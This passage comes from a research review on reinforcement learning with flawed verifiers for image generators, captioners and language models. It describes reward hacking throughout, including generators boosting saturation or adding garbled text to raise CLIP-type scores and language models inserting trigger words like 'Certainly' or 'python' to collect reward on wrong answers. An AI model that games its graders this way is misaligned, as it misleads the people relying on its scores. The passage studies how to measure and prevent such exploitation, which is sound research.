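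Exploitation didn't always make the final model worse overall. On WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o judges the pictures, the smaller Janus-Pro improved in realism, beauty and consistency with the prompt under every reward. For the larger Janus-Pro, the HPSv2 reward raised beauty from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416.

The last grader in the table, ArtifactReward, is the team's remedy. It uses a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to judge whether the picture contains unrealistic faults, with a prompt that the team optimized automatically on about 200 examples. Adding it to HPSv2 raised the larger model's realism to 0.661, but consistency recovered only to 0.426, slightly below its starting value.

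Much larger generators have the same problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes training FLUX.2 dev, which has 32 billion parameters, with PickScore as the only reward. The score kept rising while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then declined. Even the best of five checkpoints won only 46% of comparisons with the untrained model with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, and 52% with GPT-5.4. Adding more CLIP-type graders evidently gave little protection. An existing recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with added rewards for composition and legible text in some stages, won only 29% and 40% with the same judges.

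A bigger verifier didn't prevent exploitation either, so the weakness isn't limited to small contrastive encoders. The team trained its own preference model, with 27 billion parameters, on about 5 million human votes. When this model was used alone, its score also kept rising after the pictures had stopped improving. The best checkpoint trained with it won 51% of comparisons with Gemini as judge and 42% with GPT-5.4 as judge.

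The results improved a lot when the team added checklists of questions about each prompt for a vision-language model to answer. The team then examined 205 failures by the best of these models and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled writing, much as had happened with the turtles three years earlier, and it turned requested illustrations into realistic photographs.

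Ban and colleagues built detectors for both faults and tried two ways of using them. The bonus version gave the generator extra reward for avoiding a fault. The veto version cancelled any positive preference reward when a detector found a fault, but gave no reward for avoiding one. With PickScore as the preference reward, the veto version won 57% of comparisons and the bonus version won 42%. They had chosen the veto because a bonus would give the generator another score to exploit.

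The veto alone brought no overall gain, since the model trained without it won about as often. But averaging the weights of the two models worked better than using either one alone. In blind public votes, the averaged model, trained with the larger preference model, rated 69 Elo points above the original FLUX.2 dev, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. A reward that a generator exploits when it is the only reward can therefore still be useful in combination with others.

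### Faults outside the catalogue

An obvious reply is that most of these faults, such as glaring colours, extra limbs, stray writing and unwanted photorealism, have little to do with the encoders' known blind spots in word order, attribute binding, counting and negation. An encoder that can't tell a red cube from a blue one in a mixed scene may well push a generator towards brighter cubes, but it won't necessarily push it towards swapping the cubes' colours.

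The formula at the start of this section suggests why. A fault spreads if it raises the score, and a swapped pair of colours usually scores nearly the same as the right pair, but HPSv2 responds strongly to saturation, and in the wrong direction. A list of what an encoder fails to detect is therefore a poor guide to what a generator will exploit, and it is more useful to know what raises the score without improving the picture.

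The reply doesn't account for every case. The captioners exploited CLIP's tolerance of jumbled words, and the simulated reward in Montezuma shows how a reward that ignores order can affect an agent. The turtles are a mixed case, because the generator exploited one weakness, towards written words, to get credit for a number of turtles it hadn't drawn.

Negation is a natural place to look for more evidence, because CLIP often scores a false statement higher than a true one, at least when it compares captions. But none of these experiments reports how often a trained generator draws something the prompt excludes. The nearest example, from Ban and colleagues, did not involve a contrastive encoder. The prompt asked for toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but a generator rewarded for human preference and for including everything in the prompt added a solid wooden horse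 on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that such extra objects make it easier for the judge to recognize what the prompt asked for.

The available evidence on attribute binding is against this view. If a generator were learning to swap colours, its colour score should fall. Janus-Pro's colour score rose when Jiang and colleagues trained it on HPSv2, even if part of the gain came from leaving out fewer objects.

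## The view that the errors persist but are hidden

A third view is that training against a flawed verifier usually results in an error that nobody measures. This can happen without any intent to hide the error, either because the test relies on the same encoder as the verifier or because the policy drifts away from outputs in which the error would show. Janus-Pro's gain in colour after training on HPSv2 is therefore only as convincing as the test that measured it. The argument for this view is based on how the tests work, not on a count of trained models with hidden errors.

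### How the main benchmarks score a picture

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of two backpacks". An object detector trained on COCO photographs finds each object and its outline in the generated picture. A program then counts the objects and compares the positions of their centres. To check colour, it cuts out one object at a time, replaces the background with grey, and has CLIP choose between phrases such as "a photo of a red bus" and "a photo of a green bus". A picture passes only if it matches every detail in the prompt.

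*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) extends the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues used, with a different grader for each kind of prompt. For colour, shape and texture, a question-answering model called BLIP answers one question per object, such as "a green bench?" and "a red car?", and the score is the product of its probabilities of answering "yes". A detector grades positions and counts. CLIPScore is the standard score for actions such as watching or holding. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a larger vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to answer one question about each detail.

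| Skill | GenEval | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of two objects | detector, then CLIP on each cut-out | BLIP, one question per object | Qwen3-VL |
| Counting | detector, 2 to 4 objects | detector, 1 to 8 | Qwen3-VL, 2 to 7 |
| Position | detector | detector | Qwen3-VL |
| Who does what to whom | not tested | CLIPScore | Qwen3-VL |
| Negation | not tested | not tested | not tested |

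The last row is the simplest case of a hidden error. A generator that draws cars whenever the prompt says "no cars" could get full marks on all three benchmarks.

### When the test uses the verifier's encoder

Suppose a developer trains a generator on CLIPScore and tests it with CLIPScore on the prompt "a dog chasing a cat". CLIP gives a cosine of 0.310 to any picture with both animals, whichever is chasing, and 0.280 if one is missing. With invented numbers for 100 pictures, two different training runs could end like this:

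| Generator | One animal missing | Dog chases cat | Cat chases dog | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.298 |
| After run A | 10 | 45 | 45 | 0.307 |
| After run B | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0.307 |

Run A produced more correct pictures. Run B produced no additional correct ones but doubled the number with the roles reversed. The test showed the same improvement for both runs.

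Real gains in this category are about that size. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on its own best pictures, which they selected with the benchmark's own metrics. For actions, that metric was CLIPScore. As a control, they tuned another copy with different graders. They also had GPT-4V, a large vision-language model, score a sample of the pictures:

| Generator | CLIPScore on actions | GPT-4V on actions |
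|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.313 | 0.815 |
| Tuned with the benchmark's metrics | 0.319 | 0.842 |
| Tuned with other graders | 0.316 | 0.856 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.300 | 0.917 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 0.313 | 0.921 |

The tuned Stable Diffusion 2 gets a higher CLIPScore than DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1, although GPT-4V rates both far above it. The three highest CLIPScores among the 12 generators compared all belong to models tuned by this method.

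This is only a mild case of hiding, though. Human raters scored Stable Diffusion 2 at 98% of the maximum on actions before tuning and 99% after, so there was hardly any error to hide. Unlike GPT-4V, they also preferred the version tuned with the benchmark's metrics to the control. The control was not fully independent, because its reward for actions used CLIP's text encoder to compare a caption of the picture with the prompt.

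GenEval's use of CLIP is less worrying than it sounds, because CLIP gets one object at a time and doesn't have to work out which colour belongs to which object. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that redraws or edits a picture until it passes a list of checks. The system checks attributes in a similar way, by applying a small SigLIP 2 encoder to cropped objects. GPT-5.6 Sol audited a sample of these decisions and agreed with 98.5% of the encoder's acceptances. But the encoder accepted only 51% of the attributes that GPT-5.6 Sol judged correct, so its mistakes were mostly rejections.

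Some risk remains even with cut-outs. CLIP has to pick a single colour, so a cube streaked with red and blue passes as red if red scores slightly higher. A generator trained using the same CLIP model could learn to draw such cubes, and they would still pass.

### Benchmarks that go out of date

GenEval was a reasonable test when it appeared. It agreed with human annotators on 83% of pictures, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88%. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison two years later with eight generators and more than 23,000 human judgements. These are five of the eight, in order of release:

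| Generator | Passed by GenEval | Passed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The gap has grown to 17.7 percentage points, and GenEval ranks Qwen-Image above Gemini, while people rate Gemini slightly higher. Kamath and colleagues blame the detector, which was trained on COCO photographs and often can't recognize objects in the more varied pictures of newer generators. Toothbrushes in COCO are usually in bathrooms or in someone's hand, and when one generator correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird.

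Mun and colleagues found the same problem in 2026. GenEval had failed 227 of their system's pictures, and when they gave these to GPT-5.5, it accepted 190:

| GenEval task | Failed by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of two objects | 90 | 75 |
| Colour of one object | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| One object | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 could be too lenient, but the human study supports the same conclusion. Both results mainly concern correct pictures that GenEval failed, whereas a hidden error is a wrong picture that passes. The audit covered only failed pictures, so it can't show how many wrong ones passed. But GenEval passed more of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures than people did, so it must have passed some wrong ones.

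Correct pictures that GenEval wrongly fails can still help hide errors. GenEval underrates Qwen-Image by 11 points, so training could raise the model's score by that much just by making its correct pictures look more like COCO photographs. Such a gain could offset a real loss in colour binding and leave the score unchanged.

GenEval also hides errors by being too easy. When Gemini received longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people judged 96.7% of its pictures correct. GenEval 2 is much harder, with 800 prompts of 3 to 10 details each, and half of its 40 kinds of object are not in COCO. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven details: two objects, two counts, two attributes and a position. According to human judges, no generator got every detail right in more than 35.8% of its pictures. The best generators drew the requested objects 99% of the time but the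 requested number only about 70% of the time.

The benchmark's automatic score, Soft-TIFA, uses the probability that Qwen3-VL assigns to the right answer for each detail. In one picture of the bicycles and cows, both counts were wrong and got probabilities near zero, while the other five details got 0.99. The ordinary average is 0.71, which approximates the share of details that are right. The geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of the probabilities, is 0.01, because one or two bad errors lower it sharply even when the other details are correct. Newer generators still have trouble with this test. Mun and colleagues report a geometric-mean score of 42% for FLUX.2 dev.

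### Leaving the subject out

A captioner can also avoid mistakes by saying less. Suppose CLIP scores a caption 0.310 if it gives the right number of dogs, 0.300 if it gives a wrong number, and 0.308 if it just says "dogs". A captioner that counts correctly 70% of the time averages 0.307 when it gives a number, so training pushes it to leave numbers out. If it gave a number in 40 of every 100 captions before training and in 10 afterwards, the captions with a wrong number would fall from 12 to 3. That is a 75% drop in errors per caption, even though the captioner is no better at counting.

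Leaving the number out is sometimes the right choice, because "several dogs" is better than a wrong count. With these scores, giving a number raises the expected score only if the number is right more than 80% of the time. But if the verifier can't distinguish right numbers from wrong ones, the captioner will add or drop numbers depending on whether number words raise or lower the score, whether or not the numbers are right.

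Training can therefore make a captioner avoid certain wording or use more of it. The captioner that Cho and colleagues trained on CLIPScore used more relation words after training. Omission can also come from the original training data. Human captions seldom mention what is absent, so a captioner that imitates them will seldom do so either.

Omissions can hide errors from a test. An older way to grade an image generator is to have a captioner describe the picture and then compare the description with the prompt. Huang and colleagues found that BLIP's captions often left out colours. It might describe a room as having "a table, a chair, and curtains" when the prompt had asked for yellow curtains and a blue chair. In their tests on colour, ranking pictures by comparing captions with prompts matched people's rankings with a Kendall's tau of 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.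 Asking BLIP about each object instead scored 0.63. This shows that omission can weaken a test, but it doesn't show that a verifier taught BLIP to omit colours.

An image generator has less room for avoidance, because the prompt fixes what the picture must contain, but it can still simplify the scene. Ghosh and colleagues report that their detector may merge overlapping objects of the same kind into one box. T2I-CompBench++ accepts "left of" only if the two boxes hardly overlap. Kamath and colleagues point out that GenEval would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the suitcase's box lies largely inside the table's. A generator trained on such checks can score higher by spacing objects out. This is consistent with the plain, centred scenes that Hong and colleagues saw after training on a detector. The score is then weak evidence of whether the generator can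 draw a crowded scene correctly.

### How independent are the other tests?

A developer could answer that detectors and question-answering models should catch what the verifier misses, because they don't share its encoder. This works for positions. In *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used six CLIP-type encoders, one at a time, to search for starting noise that gave high-scoring pictures, without changing the generator's weights. The detector's score for positions stayed between 0.23 and 0.25, against 0.24 without the search. The score for actions, which CLIPScore supplies, rose from 0.31 to 0.32 with every encoder. Someone who looked only at CLIPScore would have reported progress on relations and missed the lack of progress on positions.

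The answer also holds fairly well for colour and counting. In Huang and colleagues' comparison with human rankings, BLIP's questions scored 0.63 on colour, compared with 0.19 for CLIPScore. On counting, the detector scored 0.43, compared with 0.16 for CLIPScore.

It is weaker for actions, where word order matters most. *T2I-FineEval* (Hosseini, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average tau of 0.18 for CLIPScore and 0.30 for the two best question-answering methods. These figures are low partly because people had rated most of the pictures as nearly perfect, which left little to rank. But GenEval 2 has the same weakness on harder prompts. For verbs such as "chasing", Qwen3-VL gave four recent generators an average of 31%, while people gave them 65%.

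Saxon et al. (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, were more pessimistic. They tested whether metrics rank pictures correctly by their errors, and found that several methods based on vision-language models did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on a hard set of errors made by real generators. Those methods date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges are probably better, but a new judge can also go out of date. When Kamath and colleagues tried VQAScore's single question with three successive versions of Qwen's vision-language model, each version agreed less with people on generators released after it. Agreement fell less when the model was asked a separate question about each detail.

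Separate questions can also miss errors, because a picture can satisfy all of them without matching the prompt. A picture with a red cube, a blue cube and a blue ball would probably get "yes" to both "a red cube?" and "a blue ball?". *GenEval 2* partly addresses this by asking what colour the objects are and how many there are.

A test also stops being independent when a developer trains on it. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) compared PickScore with GenEval 2's score on more than 300,000 pictures from four strong generators. The two scores agreed on which of two pictures of the same prompt was better only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GenEval 2 is therefore a useful check on a generator trained with PickScore. But Yu and Lu then trained generators on a reward that used GenEval 2's scoring method, with Qwen3-VL as the judge, and evaluated them on GenEval 2. They kept the training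 prompts separate from the test prompts, which prevents memorization but not errors that come from the judge. If Qwen3-VL miscounts flamingos, a generator can learn to make pictures that Qwen3-VL wrongly counts as correct, and score well on new prompts too. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reduces this risk by adding a second judge, InternVL3.5-38B, which also checks every picture for visual styles that the prompt didn't request.

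## The view that a flawed verifier can still teach the skill

A generator trained on CLIP's score can get better at counting and at putting colours on the right objects, even though CLIP does badly on tests of both. Optimists conclude that a verifier can teach a skill it hasn't mastered if it scores right pictures above wrong ones somewhat more often than the reverse, because random errors tend to cancel.

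### Gains in skills that CLIP lacks

The best-known example is Mask-GRPO, a version of GRPO for generators that fill in a picture piece by piece, starting with the pieces they predict most confidently. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models*, used it to train Show-o, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, with CLIP as the reward. The training prompts came from LAION and included none in the style of GenEval, the benchmark they used for testing:

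| GenEval category | Show-o before | Show-o after |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Counting | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Colour of one object | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Position | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Overall | 0.53 | 0.73 |

CLIP has little effect on these results, because GenEval uses it only to name the colour of individual cut-out objects. Brighter colours could be easier to name, but the score for single objects rose by only 0.03, so this can't explain much of the gain for two objects. The pictures also came slightly closer to real photographs on a standard statistical measure, which would be unexpected if the generator were exploiting CLIP.

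The size of the gain is less certain, because Luo and colleagues took the "before" scores from other papers. *SimpleAR* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) lists Show-o at 0.68 overall and 0.50 for the colours of two objects, which would make the gains much smaller. The lower baseline that Luo and colleagues used is more plausible, though, because weaker variants of Mask-GRPO finished at 0.56 to 0.66. If Show-o had started at 0.68, all of those variants would have made it worse.

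*SimpleAR* provides a second test, with measured starting scores. It trained two of its own generators using GRPO, with a large CLIP model as the reward. The overall score rose from 0.53 to 0.59 for the generator with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 0.61 to 0.63 for the one with 1.5 billion.

As with Janus-Pro, some of these gains must come from leaving out fewer objects. A rough calculation can separate this effect. Show-o's score for the colours of two objects started at 54% of its score for drawing two objects at all. If that proportion had stayed the same, the rise in the two-object score to 0.90 would have brought the colour score to 0.48. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

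| Generator and skill | Before | Expected from fewer missing objects | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o, colours | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| SimpleAR 0.5B, colours | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| SimpleAR 1.5B, colours | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Show-o, position | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| SimpleAR 0.5B, position | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| SimpleAR 1.5B, position | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The estimates are crude because the categories use different prompts. But all three generators improved on colours by 0.11 or 0.12 more than the drop in missing objects would explain, which suggests that they did get better at attribute binding. Only Show-o improved on position by more than that drop would explain.

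The *SimpleAR* experiments also cast doubt on the idea that HPSv2 improved attribute binding in Janus-Pro because it is more sensitive to binding than plain CLIP. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned version of the CLIP model used here, but as a reward it raised the colour scores less than plain CLIP did, to 0.32 and 0.38. Plain CLIP evidently gives some useful guidance on colours.

### Ranking pictures or ranking prompts

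Luo and colleagues explain their result by the way GRPO uses scores. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score, so CLIP only has to score a correct picture of four vases higher than the others drawn for the same prompt. The score doesn't have to show on its own whether the picture is correct.

The first half of this is right. If CLIP scored every picture for a prompt 0.05 too high, the advantages would stay the same. But most of CLIP's known errors are in how it ranks pictures, and subtracting the mean doesn't correct those.

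To show that CLIP ranks counts correctly, the team took ten prompts such as "a photo of four vases" and generated a correct picture for each. They then scored each picture against its own prompt and against two altered prompts, one with half the number and one with double. The original prompt scored highest all ten times. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, it averaged 36.2, against 31.0 for half the number and 31.7 for double.

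This test holds the picture fixed and varies the prompt, whereas GRPO holds the prompt fixed and varies the picture. CLIP can do the first correctly and still get the second wrong, as these invented cosines show:

| | Prompt: four vases | Prompt: eight vases |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of four vases | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Picture of eight vases | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Each picture scores higher with its own prompt, so CLIP would pass the test. But when a generator gets the prompt "four vases", the picture of eight earns the higher reward, perhaps because more vases make a picture match the word "vases" better. The test was also easy because it never compared neighbouring numbers such as four and five, and four of its ten cases only compared two objects with one.

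The gap between the two directions is large in practice. *BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) extended SugarCrepe by generating a picture for each false caption, giving 2,933 sets of two pictures and two captions. CLIP chose the right caption for both pictures in 75.8% of the sets, but the right picture for both captions in only 52.4%. People scored 90.4% and 93.0%, and guessing would give 25% either way. CLIP is still well above chance at choosing pictures, the direction that matters for an image generator, but more than half of these sets differ in which objects are present, the kind of difference CLIP detects best.

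A more direct test would have CLIP choose among several pictures that one generator drew for one prompt. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports such a test, with 800 prompts written by professional designers and nine pictures per prompt from each of two generators. Three people rated how well each picture matched its prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Basic" prompts involve objects, attributes and relations, while "advanced" ones also require skills such as counting, comparison or negation. The table gives the average human rating of the picture that each method chose:

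| Picture chosen by | DALL-E 3, basic | DALL-E 3, advanced | SDXL, basic | SDXL, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.51 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 3.02 |
| CLIPScore | 4.53 | 3.73 | 3.92 | 3.06 |
| PickScore | 4.60 | 3.81 | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| VQAScore | 4.62 | 4.05 | 4.06 | 3.29 |
| Human ratings | 4.89 | 4.46 | 4.41 | 3.70 |

On advanced prompts, CLIPScore did barely better than chance with SDXL and slightly worse with DALL-E 3. Choosing by the human ratings would have added almost 0.7 points for either generator, so better pictures were available. This is evidence against the claim that CLIP ranks pictures well enough within a group, although the ratings don't separate counting from the other advanced skills.

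Becker and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed while searching for high-scoring starting noise for the fast generator SDXL-Turbo, and their counting results are more encouraging. Two of their six encoders were versions of Latent-CLIP, a CLIP model that processes the generator's compressed picture before it is turned into pixels. The paper describes a rise in counting from 53% to 60%, but its table gives 45% for the unadjusted generator, 53% with the smaller Latent-CLIP and 60% with the larger one. The four ordinary CLIP models reached 55% to 60%.

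A detector counted the objects, so CLIP's score does seem to favour pictures with the right number of them, at least for GenEval's two to four. These small counts may explain the difference from *GenAI-Bench*, whose prompts are much more complicated. But scores for spatial relations stayed at 24% to 25% with both versions of Latent-CLIP. The search changes only the starting noise, not the generator's weights, so it shows which pictures CLIP's score favours but not what a generator would learn from it.

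Mask-GRPO also relied on more than the order of the scores. Luo and colleagues discarded roughly the tenth of groups whose scores varied least and generated new pictures for those prompts. Show-o reached 0.60 overall without this filter and 0.73 with it. The filter keeps GRPO from inflating trivial differences, but it may also remove the groups whose pictures differ only in binding.

### What the generator already knows

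Training with a verifier is easier if the generator already draws the right picture sometimes. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) measured how often this happens. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after *Flow-GRPO* training, using GenEval prompts absent from the training data. The reward came from a detector, not CLIP, so the results show what a generator can learn from a fairly accurate verifier.

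They drew 32 pictures for each prompt with each model and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If m of n pictures are right, that chance is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from n. The results differed by skill:

| Skill | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 32 attempts, before | 32 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
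| Counting | 55% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Colours of two objects | 37% | 79% | 90% | 98% |
| Position | 16% | 94% | 69% | 100% |

For almost every counting prompt, the original model got the number right at least once in 32 attempts. Training mostly made it do reliably what it could already do sometimes, and one picture from the trained model was worth about eight from the original. Show-o probably had a similar advantage. It started with a 49% success rate in counting, so if all prompts were equally hard, about 98% of its groups of six pictures would contain a correct one. For position, where it started at 11%, only about half would. The generator can't learn what a correct arrangement looks like from a group that doesn't contain one.

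*DRM* (2026) offers similar evidence with a different kind of verifier, a diffusion-based model trained only on human preferences. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the verifier's scores raised its GenEval score for counting from 0.50 to 0.80 and for the colours of two objects from 0.52 to 0.70. The verifier was not trained specifically to count, though people's preferences may partly reflect whether the number of objects is right.

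The most interesting support for the optimistic view comes from the results on position. On 31 prompts, the original model never succeeded in 32 attempts, but the trained model succeeded 93% of the time. It must have learned this largely from other prompts, because the same weights produce every picture. A verifier that is right about easy prompts might therefore teach a skill that carries over to prompts the verifier misjudges. For example, a generator rewarded by CLIP for drawing two or three dogs correctly might get better at drawing eight.

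There are two reasons for caution. If the training set also includes prompts that CLIP misjudges, the updates from those prompts push the model away from the skill. The skill also spread slowly to new objects in Zhang and Liu's own training runs, which left 20 kinds of object out of the training prompts. After 78,000 training pictures, success on previously unsolved position prompts reached 45% when both objects had appeared in training, but only 11% to 14% when one or both were new. Another 17,000 pictures brought no improvement. These were single runs on one generator, and the same detector supplied both the reward and the test results.

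### CLIP as a teacher for captioners

Before GRPO became popular for image generators, *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP to correct language models that describe pictures. Such models often mention things that aren't there. The team first checked whether CLIP could detect these mistakes. GPT-4 rewrote 1,000 good captions to add an object, change an attribute or change a relation. The team kept only the false captions that LLaVA-1.5 considered more likely than the true ones, which left 61 with an added object, 76 with a changed attribute and 119 with a changed relation. CLIP scored the true caption higher in 83% of cases for added objects and at least 59% for each of the other two kinds, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

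For training, small captioning models described a large pool of pictures and CLIP ranked the descriptions. The team kept only pairs of similar length with a clear gap between their scores, typically more than 0.02 in cosine. Direct preference optimization on about 750,000 pairs, including some questions and answers, then raised LLaVA-1.5's score on AMBER, a benchmark with human annotations, from 83.5 to 89.6. The AMBER score combines two measures:

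AMBER = (100 − invented objects + F1) / 2

The first is the percentage of mentioned objects that aren't in the picture, which fell from 7.8 to 3.7. F1, which measures accuracy on yes-or-no questions, rose from 74.7 to 82.9. The descriptions also covered slightly fewer of the objects present, 47.8%, down from 51.0%, so the model may have avoided some mistakes by saying less, though that can't explain its better answers to the questions.

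This is good evidence that CLIP can teach a model something useful, and the benchmark doesn't depend on CLIP. But invented objects are the mistake CLIP detects best, and the paper doesn't separately report how much the model improved on attributes and relations.

The team also compared four encoders as scorers, using a captioning model with 1.7 billion parameters. Besides AMBER, they measured how well it recognized the main object in pictures from nine datasets:

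| Scorer | AMBER | Object recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 81.4 | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.8 | 42.3% |
| SigLIP-L/16 | 85.0 | 43.9% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION data | 84.3 | 44.2% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, filtered data | 85.3 | 43.7% |

Only CLIP ViT-L/14 made the AMBER score worse, which Ouali and colleagues take as a sign that the scorer must be powerful. Size alone can't explain the result, because SigLIP-L/16 is about as large and didn't worsen the score. SigLIP may still be the better encoder, though, which would fit their explanation.

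Another hypothesis is that the harmful scorer was too similar to the policy. The captioning model uses a CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder, a higher-resolution version of the scorer's design from the same original work. If that encoder represents a shadow as a dog, the captioner may write "dog" and the scorer may reward it. A scorer whose encoder makes different errors would be more likely to detect the mistake.

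The object-recognition scores count somewhat against this explanation. CLIP ViT-L/14 improved recognition almost as much as the other scorers did, so the captioner learned something from it despite the similarity. The filter's cut-offs may also have suited some encoders' scores better than others'. Repeating the comparison with a captioner built on SigLIP could settle the matter. If similarity is the problem, SigLIP should become the harmful scorer and CLIP ViT-L/14 should help.

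### Gains where the verifier is wrong

None of these experiments reports results separately for the items that the verifier gets wrong. Suppose CLIP usually ranks the right picture first on 80 of 100 counting prompts and a wrong one first on the other 20. Show-o's rise from 49% to 69% could then have come about in very different ways:

| Possible outcome | Success on the 80 | Success on the 20 | Overall |
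|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| The skill carries over | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| The errors remain | 74% | 49% | 69% |
| The errors get worse | 79% | 29% | 69% |

Only the first of the three outcomes after training would show that the generator had learned to count where CLIP could not guide it. To establish that, researchers would have to find the prompts on which CLIP misranks the generator's own pictures, then show that the trained generator does better on those prompts when judged by a grader that doesn't share CLIP's encoder.

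The gains would also have to hold beyond GenEval's short prompts. In *Getting Space Right*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that generators trained on benchmark prompts and rule-based scores for spatial relations kept improving on the benchmark but got worse on other prompts, eventually scoring below the untrained model. Luo and colleagues avoided GenEval-style prompts when training Show-o with Mask-GRPO, which makes this decline less likely, but they tested counting and binding only on GenEval.

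## What decides which outcome occurs

Each of the four views has some evidence, so a flawed verifier doesn't always have the same effect. The effect depends largely on whether the policy can find and repeat outputs that the verifier scores too highly, and on whether the verifier ranks the policy's own outputs correctly. It also depends on whether the verifier's errors leave the scores nearly tied, skew them or reverse them, on how long training lasts, and on what the policy could already do before training.

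The best-controlled evidence comes from language models that do arithmetic or write code, because a program can check every answer and researchers can add any errors they choose to the checker.

### Can the policy find and repeat the error?

The probability of a *random* error depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. The probability of a *systematic* error also depends on something else in the prompt or output, such as a keyword or a bright colour, so a policy may learn to trigger or avoid the error.

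For random errors, one number predicts the direction of training. Take a verifier that simply accepts or rejects. It accepts a right output with probability 1 − FN, where FN is its false-negative rate, and a wrong output with probability FP, its false-positive rate. The difference between the two is

J = 1 − FP − FN

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and a verifier that accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones has a negative J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived that GRPO makes right answers more common when J is positive and less common when it is negative. They tested this on a small language model that writes Python. Unit tests checked its programs, and the team flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 updates without a KL penalty:

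| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model still improved when the checker rejected 70% of its correct programs, but it lost nearly all of its skill when J was just below zero. These results support the optimistic view. They don't settle the question for CLIP, because its errors aren't random but depend on what the prompt asks for and what is in the picture.

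Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors. They trained two open language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for 500 updates, with a checker that was perfect except for one planted error. These are the shares of new sums that the models then got right at the first attempt:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
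| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers written in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models easily avoided the systematic false negatives. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and went on learning. The systematic false positives did lasting damage, but the amount varied greatly. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did the sum as usual. It earned full reward whether or not the sum was right, so training put little pressure on it to improve. A model rewarded for "python" wrote some code and then filled in an arbitrary number.

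To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They collect the outputs that contain the trigger and average the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given them. The result is positive if outputs with the trigger are right more often than the others. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern:

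| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Outputs containing it before training | Share of right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

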